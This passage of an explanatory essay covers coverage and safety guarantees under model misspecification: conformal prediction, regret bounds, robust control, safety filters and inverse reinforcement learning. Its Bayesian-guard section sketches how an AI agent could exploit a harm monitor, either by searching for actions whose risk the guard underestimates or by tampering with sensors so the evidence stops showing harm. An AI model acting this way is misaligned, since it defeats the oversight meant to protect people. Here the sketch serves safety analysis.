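If a starts at 0.1, the average coverage after 10,000 steps is within 0.905 / 50, or about 0.018, of the target for any sequence. The equation before this bound limits the number of misses more precisely. The target allows 1,000, and the actual number can be at most 21 higher or 181 lower.

Few controllers have a guarantee this strong. This one does because an infinite interval always contains the outcome, whereas an air conditioner may fail to cool a room even at full power. But the same fact means that useless intervals can satisfy the guarantee. Someone who ignores the data and gives an infinite interval nine times out of ten, and an empty one the tenth time, achieves exactly 90% coverage.

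Adaptive conformal inference can end up doing nearly the same. Suppose a quantity grows by exactly 1% per step, and the forecaster always predicts its latest value. Each error is then larger than all earlier ones, so every finite interval based on past errors misses. With the settings above, the first 23 intervals all miss. After that a is below zero, and the method alternates between runs of infinite intervals and single misses, which occur about one step in ten. Measuring each error as a percentage of the forecast would fix this, because the percentage never changes.

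The guarantee is also weak over short periods. In a window of 500 steps that starts at an arbitrary moment, the equation allows up to 252 misses, so coverage could be as low as about 50%. Gibbs and Candès found much better coverage over windows of 500 trading days when they predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show four stocks on which a method with a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage on those four varied no more than one would expect if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing. It also did well on the other eight.

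They also proved a bound on coverage over shorter periods, but it assumed that the size of the changes was known, that a hidden Markov model generated the data, and that nobody refitted the forecaster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a successor method that adapts its step size as it runs and needs none of these assumptions. Turning its bound into one on coverage still requires assuming that coverage changes smoothly with the level.

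### Later controllers

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, take the comparison with control theory further. A PID controller combines three terms, which respond to the current error, its accumulated sum and its expected change (proportional, integral and derivative). Their simplest method adjusts the half-width q of the interval directly:

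q(t+1) = q(t) + η · (miss(t) − α)

This method never jumps to an infinite interval. If no forecast error exceeds b, the average miss rate is within (b + η) / (η · T) of the target, and the designer does not need to know b. If the errors have no bound, the guarantee can fail. For the quantity that grows by 1% per step, the errors grow exponentially while q rises by at most 0.9 · η per step, so eventually every interval misses.

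Angelopoulos and colleagues add a second term to handle unbounded errors. It grows with the accumulated excess of misses and becomes infinite if the excess gets too large. A third term, the "scorecaster", is a separate model that forecasts the next error. The guarantee on long-run average coverage holds however bad these forecasts are.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, using the ensemble forecast from official US communications and a target coverage of 80%. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble's original intervals missed eight times and the corrected ones three times. The scorecaster could learn from errors in other states, whose waves came at about the same time. On electricity demand in New South Wales, it predicted how errors varied with the time of day, and the method avoided the very wide and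 infinite intervals that adaptive conformal inference produced. The researchers caution that improvements this large require a forecaster with room for improvement.

A scorecaster can also make things worse. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024), which extends the method to forecasts several steps ahead, notes that the scorecaster helps only if the errors have a predictable pattern and the model captures it. Otherwise, it makes both coverage and the intervals more variable.

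Many controllers meet the coverage target, so it makes sense to choose among them by the width of their intervals. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran 343 PID controllers with different settings on a simulated series. With a target of 90%, all had coverage between 90.1% and 90.9%, but their widths differed. Liu and colleagues combined the controllers' intervals using the fixed-share rule, with a loss that penalises both width and misses. The combined intervals had an average width of 0.352, compared with 0.360 for a standard controller and 0.348 for the narrowest controller that met the target, which could be identified only afterwards.

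This gain of about 2% comes with a weaker guarantee. The combined interval can miss the true value even when most of the individual intervals contain it, so their coverage bounds do not apply to it. Liu and colleagues prove that its long-run miss rate stays at or below the target, but only under an additional stability condition. They also found that narrower intervals sometimes lowered coverage temporarily, especially after abrupt changes.

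### From forecasts to actions

All these bounds compare the learner with rivals on the same data. That comparison is fair if the learner's actions don't affect the data. If they do, a rival that acted differently might have seen different data and earned a different reward.

Suppose a traveller has to choose between two roads and can never turn back. One road gives a reward of 1 a day forever and the other gives nothing. He has two hypotheses about which road has the reward, one of which is true, and he weights them equally. He takes the left road, which turns out to give nothing. His total log loss is log 2, or 0.69, because he predicts perfectly after the first day. But after 1,000 days, his total reward is 1,000 less than if he had gone right.

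With a wrong model, a learner can keep losing reward even when it could switch actions at any time. For example, Thompson sampling could settle on an arm with a mean reward of 0.8 when the other arm's is 0.9. The mixture bound still holds, since the learner predicts the rewards it receives about as well as its best hypothesis does. It receives hardly any rewards from the other arm, so its mistaken belief about that arm adds almost nothing to its log loss.

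Demski and Garrabrant describe the same gap for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI's prior covers all computer programs and gives short ones more weight. By the mixture bound, it predicts nearly as well as any computable forecaster, whether or not the world is computable. Two results about its actions also assume realizability. The first is that AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from its prior, but this is nearly true by definition. The second is that a version using Thompson sampling eventually acts optimally in any environment that a program with access to random numbers could simulate. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without realizability.

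Realizability is especially hard to ensure when the environment contains other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it. If both use such a strategy, neither player's model includes the strategy the other is using.

One alternative is to drop the model and compete with the best of a fixed list of policies. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains that this is hard when the learner sees only the results of its own choices, because the regret can grow with the square root of the number of policies. If the regret is about √(N · T) for N policies and T rounds, a list of a million policies gives no useful bound until after a million rounds. The usual versions of this approach also score each policy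 on the rewards available in the rounds as they happened, ignoring how its earlier actions would have changed later rounds.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy and Pathak develop an approach that Kosoy introduced in earlier work, in which each hypothesis describes the environment only partly. For every action, it gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single one. In each round, an adversary may choose any distribution in the set. The value of an action x under hypothesis h is its worst expected reward,

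v(x) = min over the distributions P that h allows for x of (expected reward under P)

and V is the value of the best action under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret after T rounds is T · V minus its expected total reward.

One hypothesis must still be true, but only in the sense that what happens always stays within its limits. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a learner has two hypotheses:

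- Option A pays at least 0.6 on average in every round, and option B may pay anything.
- Option B pays at least 0.5 on average in every round, and option A may pay anything.

The learner can start with A and switch to B only if the average reward falls clearly below 0.6, which would show that the first hypothesis is false. As long as one of the hypotheses is true, the learner gets nearly the guaranteed value or more, even if the adversary reacts to its choices. It may still miss a better option. If A's average reward is 0.8 and B's is 0.9, the learner stays with A forever, as the Thompson sampler could. It then gets 0.1 less per round than B would give, but it has no regret in this sense because A's average reward is above the guaranteed 0.6.

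Kosoy and Pathak study a version with infinitely many actions. Each action is a point in one ball and each outcome is a point in another, and both balls can have many dimensions. The reward is a known linear function of the action and the outcome. The true hypothesis is a set of linear equations that links the action to the average outcome, and the adversary controls whatever the equations leave undetermined. The learner does not know the equations, but it sees the outcomes.

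The learner keeps a region of action and average-outcome pairs that it considers possible. The region starts small, so the learner is optimistic. It picks the action whose worst outcome within the region is best, then repeats that action and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. If the average outcome lies within the region, the reward is close to what the learner expected or better, so the learner loses little. If it lies outside, the learner enlarges the region. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically.

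Repeating each action T^(2/3) times gives a regret of about T^(2/3). A refined version stops repeating an action as soon as its outcomes are far enough from the region, which reduces the regret to about √T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average regret per round after a million rounds is 0.001 instead of 0.01. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes an older one whose regret has a known lower limit.

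The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of rounds and the size of the problem. Kosoy and Pathak report that the language model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T, and that AI systems drafted the detailed proofs from the authors' notes. The paper appeared in October 2026, so few outsiders are likely to have checked the proofs.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm almost certainly does not exist. This happens if the possible outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, or if the actions form a general shape with flat faces. In these cases, even a learner who knew the true hypothesis could not efficiently find the action with the best guaranteed value. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding that action is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. Kosoy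 and Appel had extended the regret bounds to a broader class of problems in 2025, including some with changing states, but had not shown that the learner could run efficiently.

A designer can always make some hypothesis true by adding one that allows anything. But if no other hypothesis is true, V is just the reward the learner could secure in the worst case anyway, and the guarantee adds nothing. The example of the two roads has the same problem. After a wrong first choice, neither action ever gives any reward again, so a true hypothesis has to allow a reward of zero for both actions in every round. V is then zero, and the traveller has no regret whichever road he takes.

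## Can a learner's own uncertainty support a safety guarantee?

A bound on regret does not guarantee that the next action is safe. For that, the designer needs limits on what the real system might do, and one option is to work them out from data. Suppose a heater warms a reactor by g degrees per unit of power, and the temperature must not rise by more than 10 degrees. An engineer who doesn't know g runs the heater twice at one unit of power and measures rises of 1.95 and 2.05 degrees. If every measurement is within 0.1 degrees of the truth, the first allows values of g from 1.85 to 2.05 and the second from 1.95 to 2.15, so g lies between 1.95 and 2.05. Any power up to 4.87 units (10 / 2.05, rounded down) is then safe for every value in this range, and therefore for the real heater.

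Many guarantees in learning-based control rely on a set of possible systems inferred from data. The designer makes the controller safe for every system in the set, so the real system is safe if it belongs to the set. The heater example involves no probability because the measurement error has a hard limit. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so a set built from data with this noise contains the real system only with some probability, and the safety guarantee holds with the same probability.

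### When the assumed limit is too small

Suppose the heater's measurement errors are independent and equally likely to take any value up to 0.3 degrees in either direction, while the engineer still assumes a limit of 0.1. Each measurement's interval then contains the true g only a third of the time, and the combined set contains it only if every interval does. After two measurements, the chance that the combined set contains the true g is 11%. In another 44% of cases the intervals overlap but the overlap excludes the true g, so the engineer relies on a false guarantee from a set that looks plausible. After five measurements there is a 95% chance that no value of g fits them all, so the engineer can tell that the assumed limit was wrong.

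This warning may never appear if the errors are not independent. Suppose the thermometer understates every rise by 0.2 degrees, give or take 0.05. If the true g is 2.2, all the readings fall between 1.95 and 2.05, and their intervals always overlap. A power of 4.88 units then warms the reactor by 10.7 degrees.

### From data to a robust controller

*Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) gives a more realistic version of the chain. The plant is known except for one function φ, which describes how a component responds to its input. The paper uses Gaussian process regression to learn φ. This method starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it with noisy samples. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the function's values at different points are related. The regression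 gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every point x.

Engineers might be tempted to use μ(x) plus or minus two standard deviations as the set of possible functions. But credible intervals can contain the truth less often than their label suggests, so Fiedler and colleagues use a wider band,

|φ(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β · σ(x) for all x,

and β is B plus a term that depends on the noise level, the data and the desired confidence. B is an assumed limit on the function's norm, a number that is larger for functions that are larger or vary more sharply. If the norm of φ is at most B and the noise is independent with sufficiently thin tails, the band contains the whole function with probability at least 1 − δ.

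The next step is to find two straight lines through the origin that enclose every function in the band. One can then use robust control theory to design a controller that works for any function between those lines. Fiedler and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this controller stabilises the real system and achieves the performance level calculated for the worst function in the set.

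The method was tested on a model of a distillation column. The performance level is an upper bound on how much the system can amplify outside signals into tracking errors and control effort, so lower is better.

| Source of the set | Slopes of the two lines | Guaranteed performance level |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge only | −0.9 and 0.9 | 10.56 |
| 50 noisy samples, δ = 0.001 | −0.25 and 0.55 | 3.16 |

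The true function lies between slopes of −0.06 and 0.36, so the learned set contained it. More samples narrowed the set and improved the guaranteed performance.

The 99.9% means that if many engineers each collected their own samples and followed the procedure, on average at most one in a thousand would get a set that excludes the real function. Fiedler and colleagues knew φ in their simulation, so they could set B to twice its true norm, but a designer who doesn't know φ has to choose B another way.

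Data can show that B is too small, but never that it is large enough, because for any finite set of samples, the kernel used here allows functions that pass through the same points and have an arbitrarily tall spike between two of them. If the samples are free of noise and the true norm is three times B, the error between samples can reach three times the half-width of the band, even though the estimate fits every sample perfectly. Fiedler and colleagues remark that earlier researchers using the same kind of bound found it hard to apply, so they chose their sets by rules of thumb and lost all their guarantees.

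Other methods rely on an assumption about the system's order, the number of variables in its state. The assumed order was also wrong in the Rohrs counterexample. Schoellig and colleagues describe Willems' fundamental lemma, which lets an engineer represent every possible trajectory of a linear system as a combination of pieces of one recorded trajectory. Representing trajectories of L steps from a system of order n requires a recorded input varied enough to pass a rank test of order L + n. An engineer who takes n to be 1 when it is 3 may record an input with too little variety and then wrongly rule out some possible behaviour.

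### Safety filters that plan ahead

A safety filter checks the actions of another controller, which may itself be a learned one with no guarantees. Before each action, a predictive safety filter looks for a sequence of T inputs that

- starts as close as possible to the input the controller wants,
- keeps the predicted state within its limits at every step, and
- ends in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the system safe forever.

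If such a sequence starts with exactly the desired input, the filter lets that input through. Otherwise, it changes the input as little as it can. After each action, the rest of the sequence is still a valid plan, so the filter always has a safe option as long as the model is right.

Schoellig and colleagues compare the predictive filter with two other designs. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe region in advance, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A control barrier function checks a condition one step ahead, which takes little computation, but finding a suitable function is generally difficult for nonlinear systems. The predictive filter needs only a small safe region at the end of its plan, but it requires more computation while the system is running.

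When the model is uncertain, the filter has to leave a margin for prediction error. Suppose the next state is a · x + b · u plus a disturbance of at most 0.3, and the estimates of a and b may be off by up to 0.1 and 0.2. If the controller keeps |x| ≤ 5 and |u| ≤ 2, the prediction error is at most 0.1 · 5 + 0.2 · 2 + 0.3 = 1.2. The model error grows with the state, but it stays bounded because the controller limits the state. If a larger disturbance than expected pushes x to 10, the bound no longer applies.

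A margin that is too small can lead to a crash, as when a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second. If the filter's model assumes that the brakes slow the car by at least 8 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is at most 20² / (2 · 8) = 25 metres, so the filter allows full speed until the car is 25 metres from the wall. On a wet road the brakes slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second, and the stopping distance is 40 metres. The car hits the wall at about 12 metres per second. Replanning at every step cannot help, since the car is already braking as hard as it can.

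When a learned model gives probabilities instead of hard limits, the controller can base its margin on the predicted standard deviation. In an example by Schoellig and colleagues, a car crosses unfamiliar terrain with a speed limit of 0.6. The controller has a Gaussian process model of the terrain and requires

predicted speed + β · (standard deviation of speed) ≤ 0.6

With β = 0, the car exceeded the limit. Raising β to 2 reduced the violations but made the car perform its task less well. Adding data from a stretch of terrain the first samples had missed made the model more certain, and the car then performed better at β = 2 without exceeding the limit.

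The margin depends on the model's own standard deviation. In another of their examples, a wrong kernel setting gave a biased estimate of the terrain with too little uncertainty. If the reported standard deviation is half the true one, a margin of two reported standard deviations is only one true standard deviation. With Gaussian errors, the chance of exceeding the limit at a given moment is then 16% instead of 2%.

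An October 2026 survey describes many methods and several unsolved practical problems. Confidence regions for predicted states are often hard to obtain or too wide to be useful. Suitable final safe regions can be hard to construct, so engineers may resort to sampling, backup controllers or limits that the system may occasionally break. Reliable uncertainty estimates for neural networks remain difficult to obtain, and a system that learns during operation must also preserve its guarantees after each update.

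### A Bayesian guard for AI agents

Could the same approach stop an AI agent from taking harmful actions? Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guard that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. The guard keeps a belief over hypotheses about the world, each of which gives its own probability of harm. It does not simply average them, because the true hypothesis may be in the minority. Suppose the belief is as follows:

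| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 6.7%, so a guard with a limit of 10% would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues instead pick the hypothesis with the largest product, here B, and use its estimate of 50%, so the guard rejects the action.

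For independent data, they prove that this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. The true hypothesis eventually has the largest weight, so any other hypothesis that then has a larger product must give a higher probability of harm. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, and in our example the estimate of 50% is still too low if C is true.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees. The weight of the true hypothesis may then never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior weight. For a prior weight of 1% and δ = 5%, this lower bound is 0.0005. The true probability of harm is therefore at most the largest product divided by 0.0005. In our example this gives an upper bound of 80, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

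Bengio and colleagues derive a better bound by first discarding implausible hypotheses. They rank the hypotheses by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. The guard then uses the highest probability of harm among the remaining hypotheses. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis always stays in the set and the guard's estimate is never too low. In the example, α = 0.05 would discard C and give an estimate of 50%, but the guarantee requires α below 0.0005, which keeps all three hypotheses and gives 90%.

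Both bounds assume realizability, and the second also requires the designer to know roughly how much prior weight the truth has. In a rich set of hypotheses, that weight may be extremely small. For example, if the prior weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis and the true one takes 100 bits, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰, and α must be smaller still. The guard would then keep a huge number of hypotheses, any of which could block an action.

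If no hypothesis is true, Berk's theorem doesn't rescue the bound on harm, because the best-fitting hypothesis can still badly underestimate a rare disaster.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a game with ten levers. Each lever had a list of ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of its features that also appeared on a hidden list. The agent saw each lever's features and learned about the hidden list from noisy rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. Each game lasted at most 25 rounds, and each guard played 10,000 games.

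With α near 0, the guard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a guard that uses the average probability of harm. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. The guard therefore appears to have had little practical use at the settings where the theorem applies. In a separate test without a guard, estimates made with larger values of α were high enough more often than the theorem guarantees, but they were usually too low for actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

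Even a guard that knew the true hidden list allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. A 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% risk of an explosion over the game. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 1,000 actions requires a limit of about 0.001% per action, and therefore much more accurate estimates.

The hidden list was always among the hypotheses, so the experiment didn't test a wrong model. There were also few enough hypotheses for a computer to calculate the belief exactly. Bengio and colleagues list among their open problems what to do when no hypothesis is right and when the belief can't be calculated exactly. They suggest using hypotheses that explain only part of the world, which could remove the need for one hypothesis that is right about everything. Kosoy and Pathak's partial hypotheses, from the last section, are one way to make that idea precise, although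 their guarantee concerns regret rather than harm.

Calculating the belief for realistic hypotheses will require approximations, perhaps by neural networks. An agent may then find actions whose risk the approximation underestimates. If the approximation badly underestimates the risk of one action in 100,000, a random test will seldom reveal the problem, but an agent that searches a million actions for the most rewarding one the guard allows will come across about ten such mistakes.

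The guard must also learn what counts as harm. One hypothesis may describe when harm occurs, and another when sensors record it. These agree as long as the sensors work, so the data cannot separate them, and if α is small enough the guard will probably keep both. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guard can reject the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the records would favour the second hypothesis.

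### Inferring preferences from behaviour

One way to teach a system what people want is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's preferences from their actions. It represents the preferences as a reward function and the behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It also needs a behavioural model that links the two. The most common are:

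- optimality, where the person always takes a best action;
- Boltzmann rationality, where the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β · value), so better actions are likelier and β measures how consistently the person chooses them;
- maximum causal entropy, where the person maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably.

All of these models are much simpler than real people. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which mistakes each model tolerates. Suppose the learner assumes the model f, but the person behaves according to g. If the person's true reward is R*, the learner sees the policy g(R*) and infers some reward R such that f(R) = g(R*). The model f is robust to this mistake if every such R is close enough to R*. In the 2023 paper, "close enough" means either that the two rewards have the same best policies or, more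 strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Mistakes that preserve the best policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action has some chance and the best are the likeliest | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

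Suppose someone chooses their favourite of three dishes 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, even though they like the second much more than the third. A learner who assumes Boltzmann rationality will identify the favourite correctly but conclude that the person likes the other two equally. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner has only the value of β wrong, the learner misjudges the size of every difference by the same factor but still ranks the dishes correctly.

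None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate, the factor by which a person values rewards less for each step of delay. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the error can become. It uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. A model is ε-robust to a mistake if the distance between R and R* never exceeds ε, the distance also stays within ε when the model is right, and the learner never sees a policy its model rules out.

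They prove that for any ε below 0.5, none of the standard models is ε-robust to any error in the discount rate, however small, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of errors about where each action leads. A distance of 0.5, which they describe as very large, corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the two rewards after removing the parts that don't affect the ranking.

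Such a small mistake can matter because some rewards cancel out at exactly one discount rate. Suppose a person values tomorrow's rewards at 0.90 of today's and prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit, but a learner assumes a rate of 0.91. One reward that fits the person's choices perfectly under this assumption adds to coffee a gain of 1,000 today and a loss of 1,098.9 tomorrow. At 0.91 the gain and loss cancel, because 0.91 · 1,098.9 = 1,000. At the person's real rate they leave a net gain of 11, so this reward puts coffee ahead of tea by 10 units. Scaling up both the gain and the loss produces the same reversal for a smaller error in the rate.

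These theorems concern the worst case, and a learner that favours simple rewards might never consider such a loan. But real preferences include large sacrifices now for benefits later, as with studying, and the learner cannot rule them out without other information. Limiting the possible rewards can help, though the limit needs its own justification. Skalse and Abate mention, for example, that the discount rate becomes harmless if only a single kind of event carries a reward.

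The 2024 paper also covers small errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from a limited number of observations. With such errors, no continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, guarantees any distance below 1. If one option is better by 0.01 and β is 1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses it 50.25% of the time, so a small error in the estimated frequency can reverse the inferred preference. This mistake can be serious because the learner usually doesn't know β, and a careless person with strong preferences can behave in the same way as someone who is almost indifferent.

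More accurate behavioural models can reduce these errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and less wrong models caused smaller ones. Learning the behavioural model from the same data does not easily solve the problem. The paper also reports a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner which prefers the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model will always have degenerate solutions available, which explain the behaviour but miss what the person wants.

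### What a posterior cannot certify

Each of these guarantees depends on a set containing the real case: the possible systems must include the plant, the guard's hypotheses must include the truth, or the patterns that the behavioural model allows for must include the person's behaviour. The learner's own belief cannot establish this, because its weights add up to 1 whether or not the truth is among the hypotheses.

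A learner could try to represent this doubt by giving 5% of its prior weight to "none of the above". Bayes' rule can update that weight only if the learner specifies how probable the data would be under "none of the above". That specification is another model, which may also be wrong. The guard would also need a probability of harm under this extra hypothesis. If the designer sets it to 1, the guard will reject every action while the hypothesis stays in its set. If the designer sets it lower, the guarantee depends on the value chosen.

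Evidence for the claim has to come from outside the learner's belief. The heater's engineer can check the thermometer against a better instrument, and a car maker can test the brakes on wet roads. An equivalent test is much harder to specify for a person's behaviour or an AI agent's whole environment.
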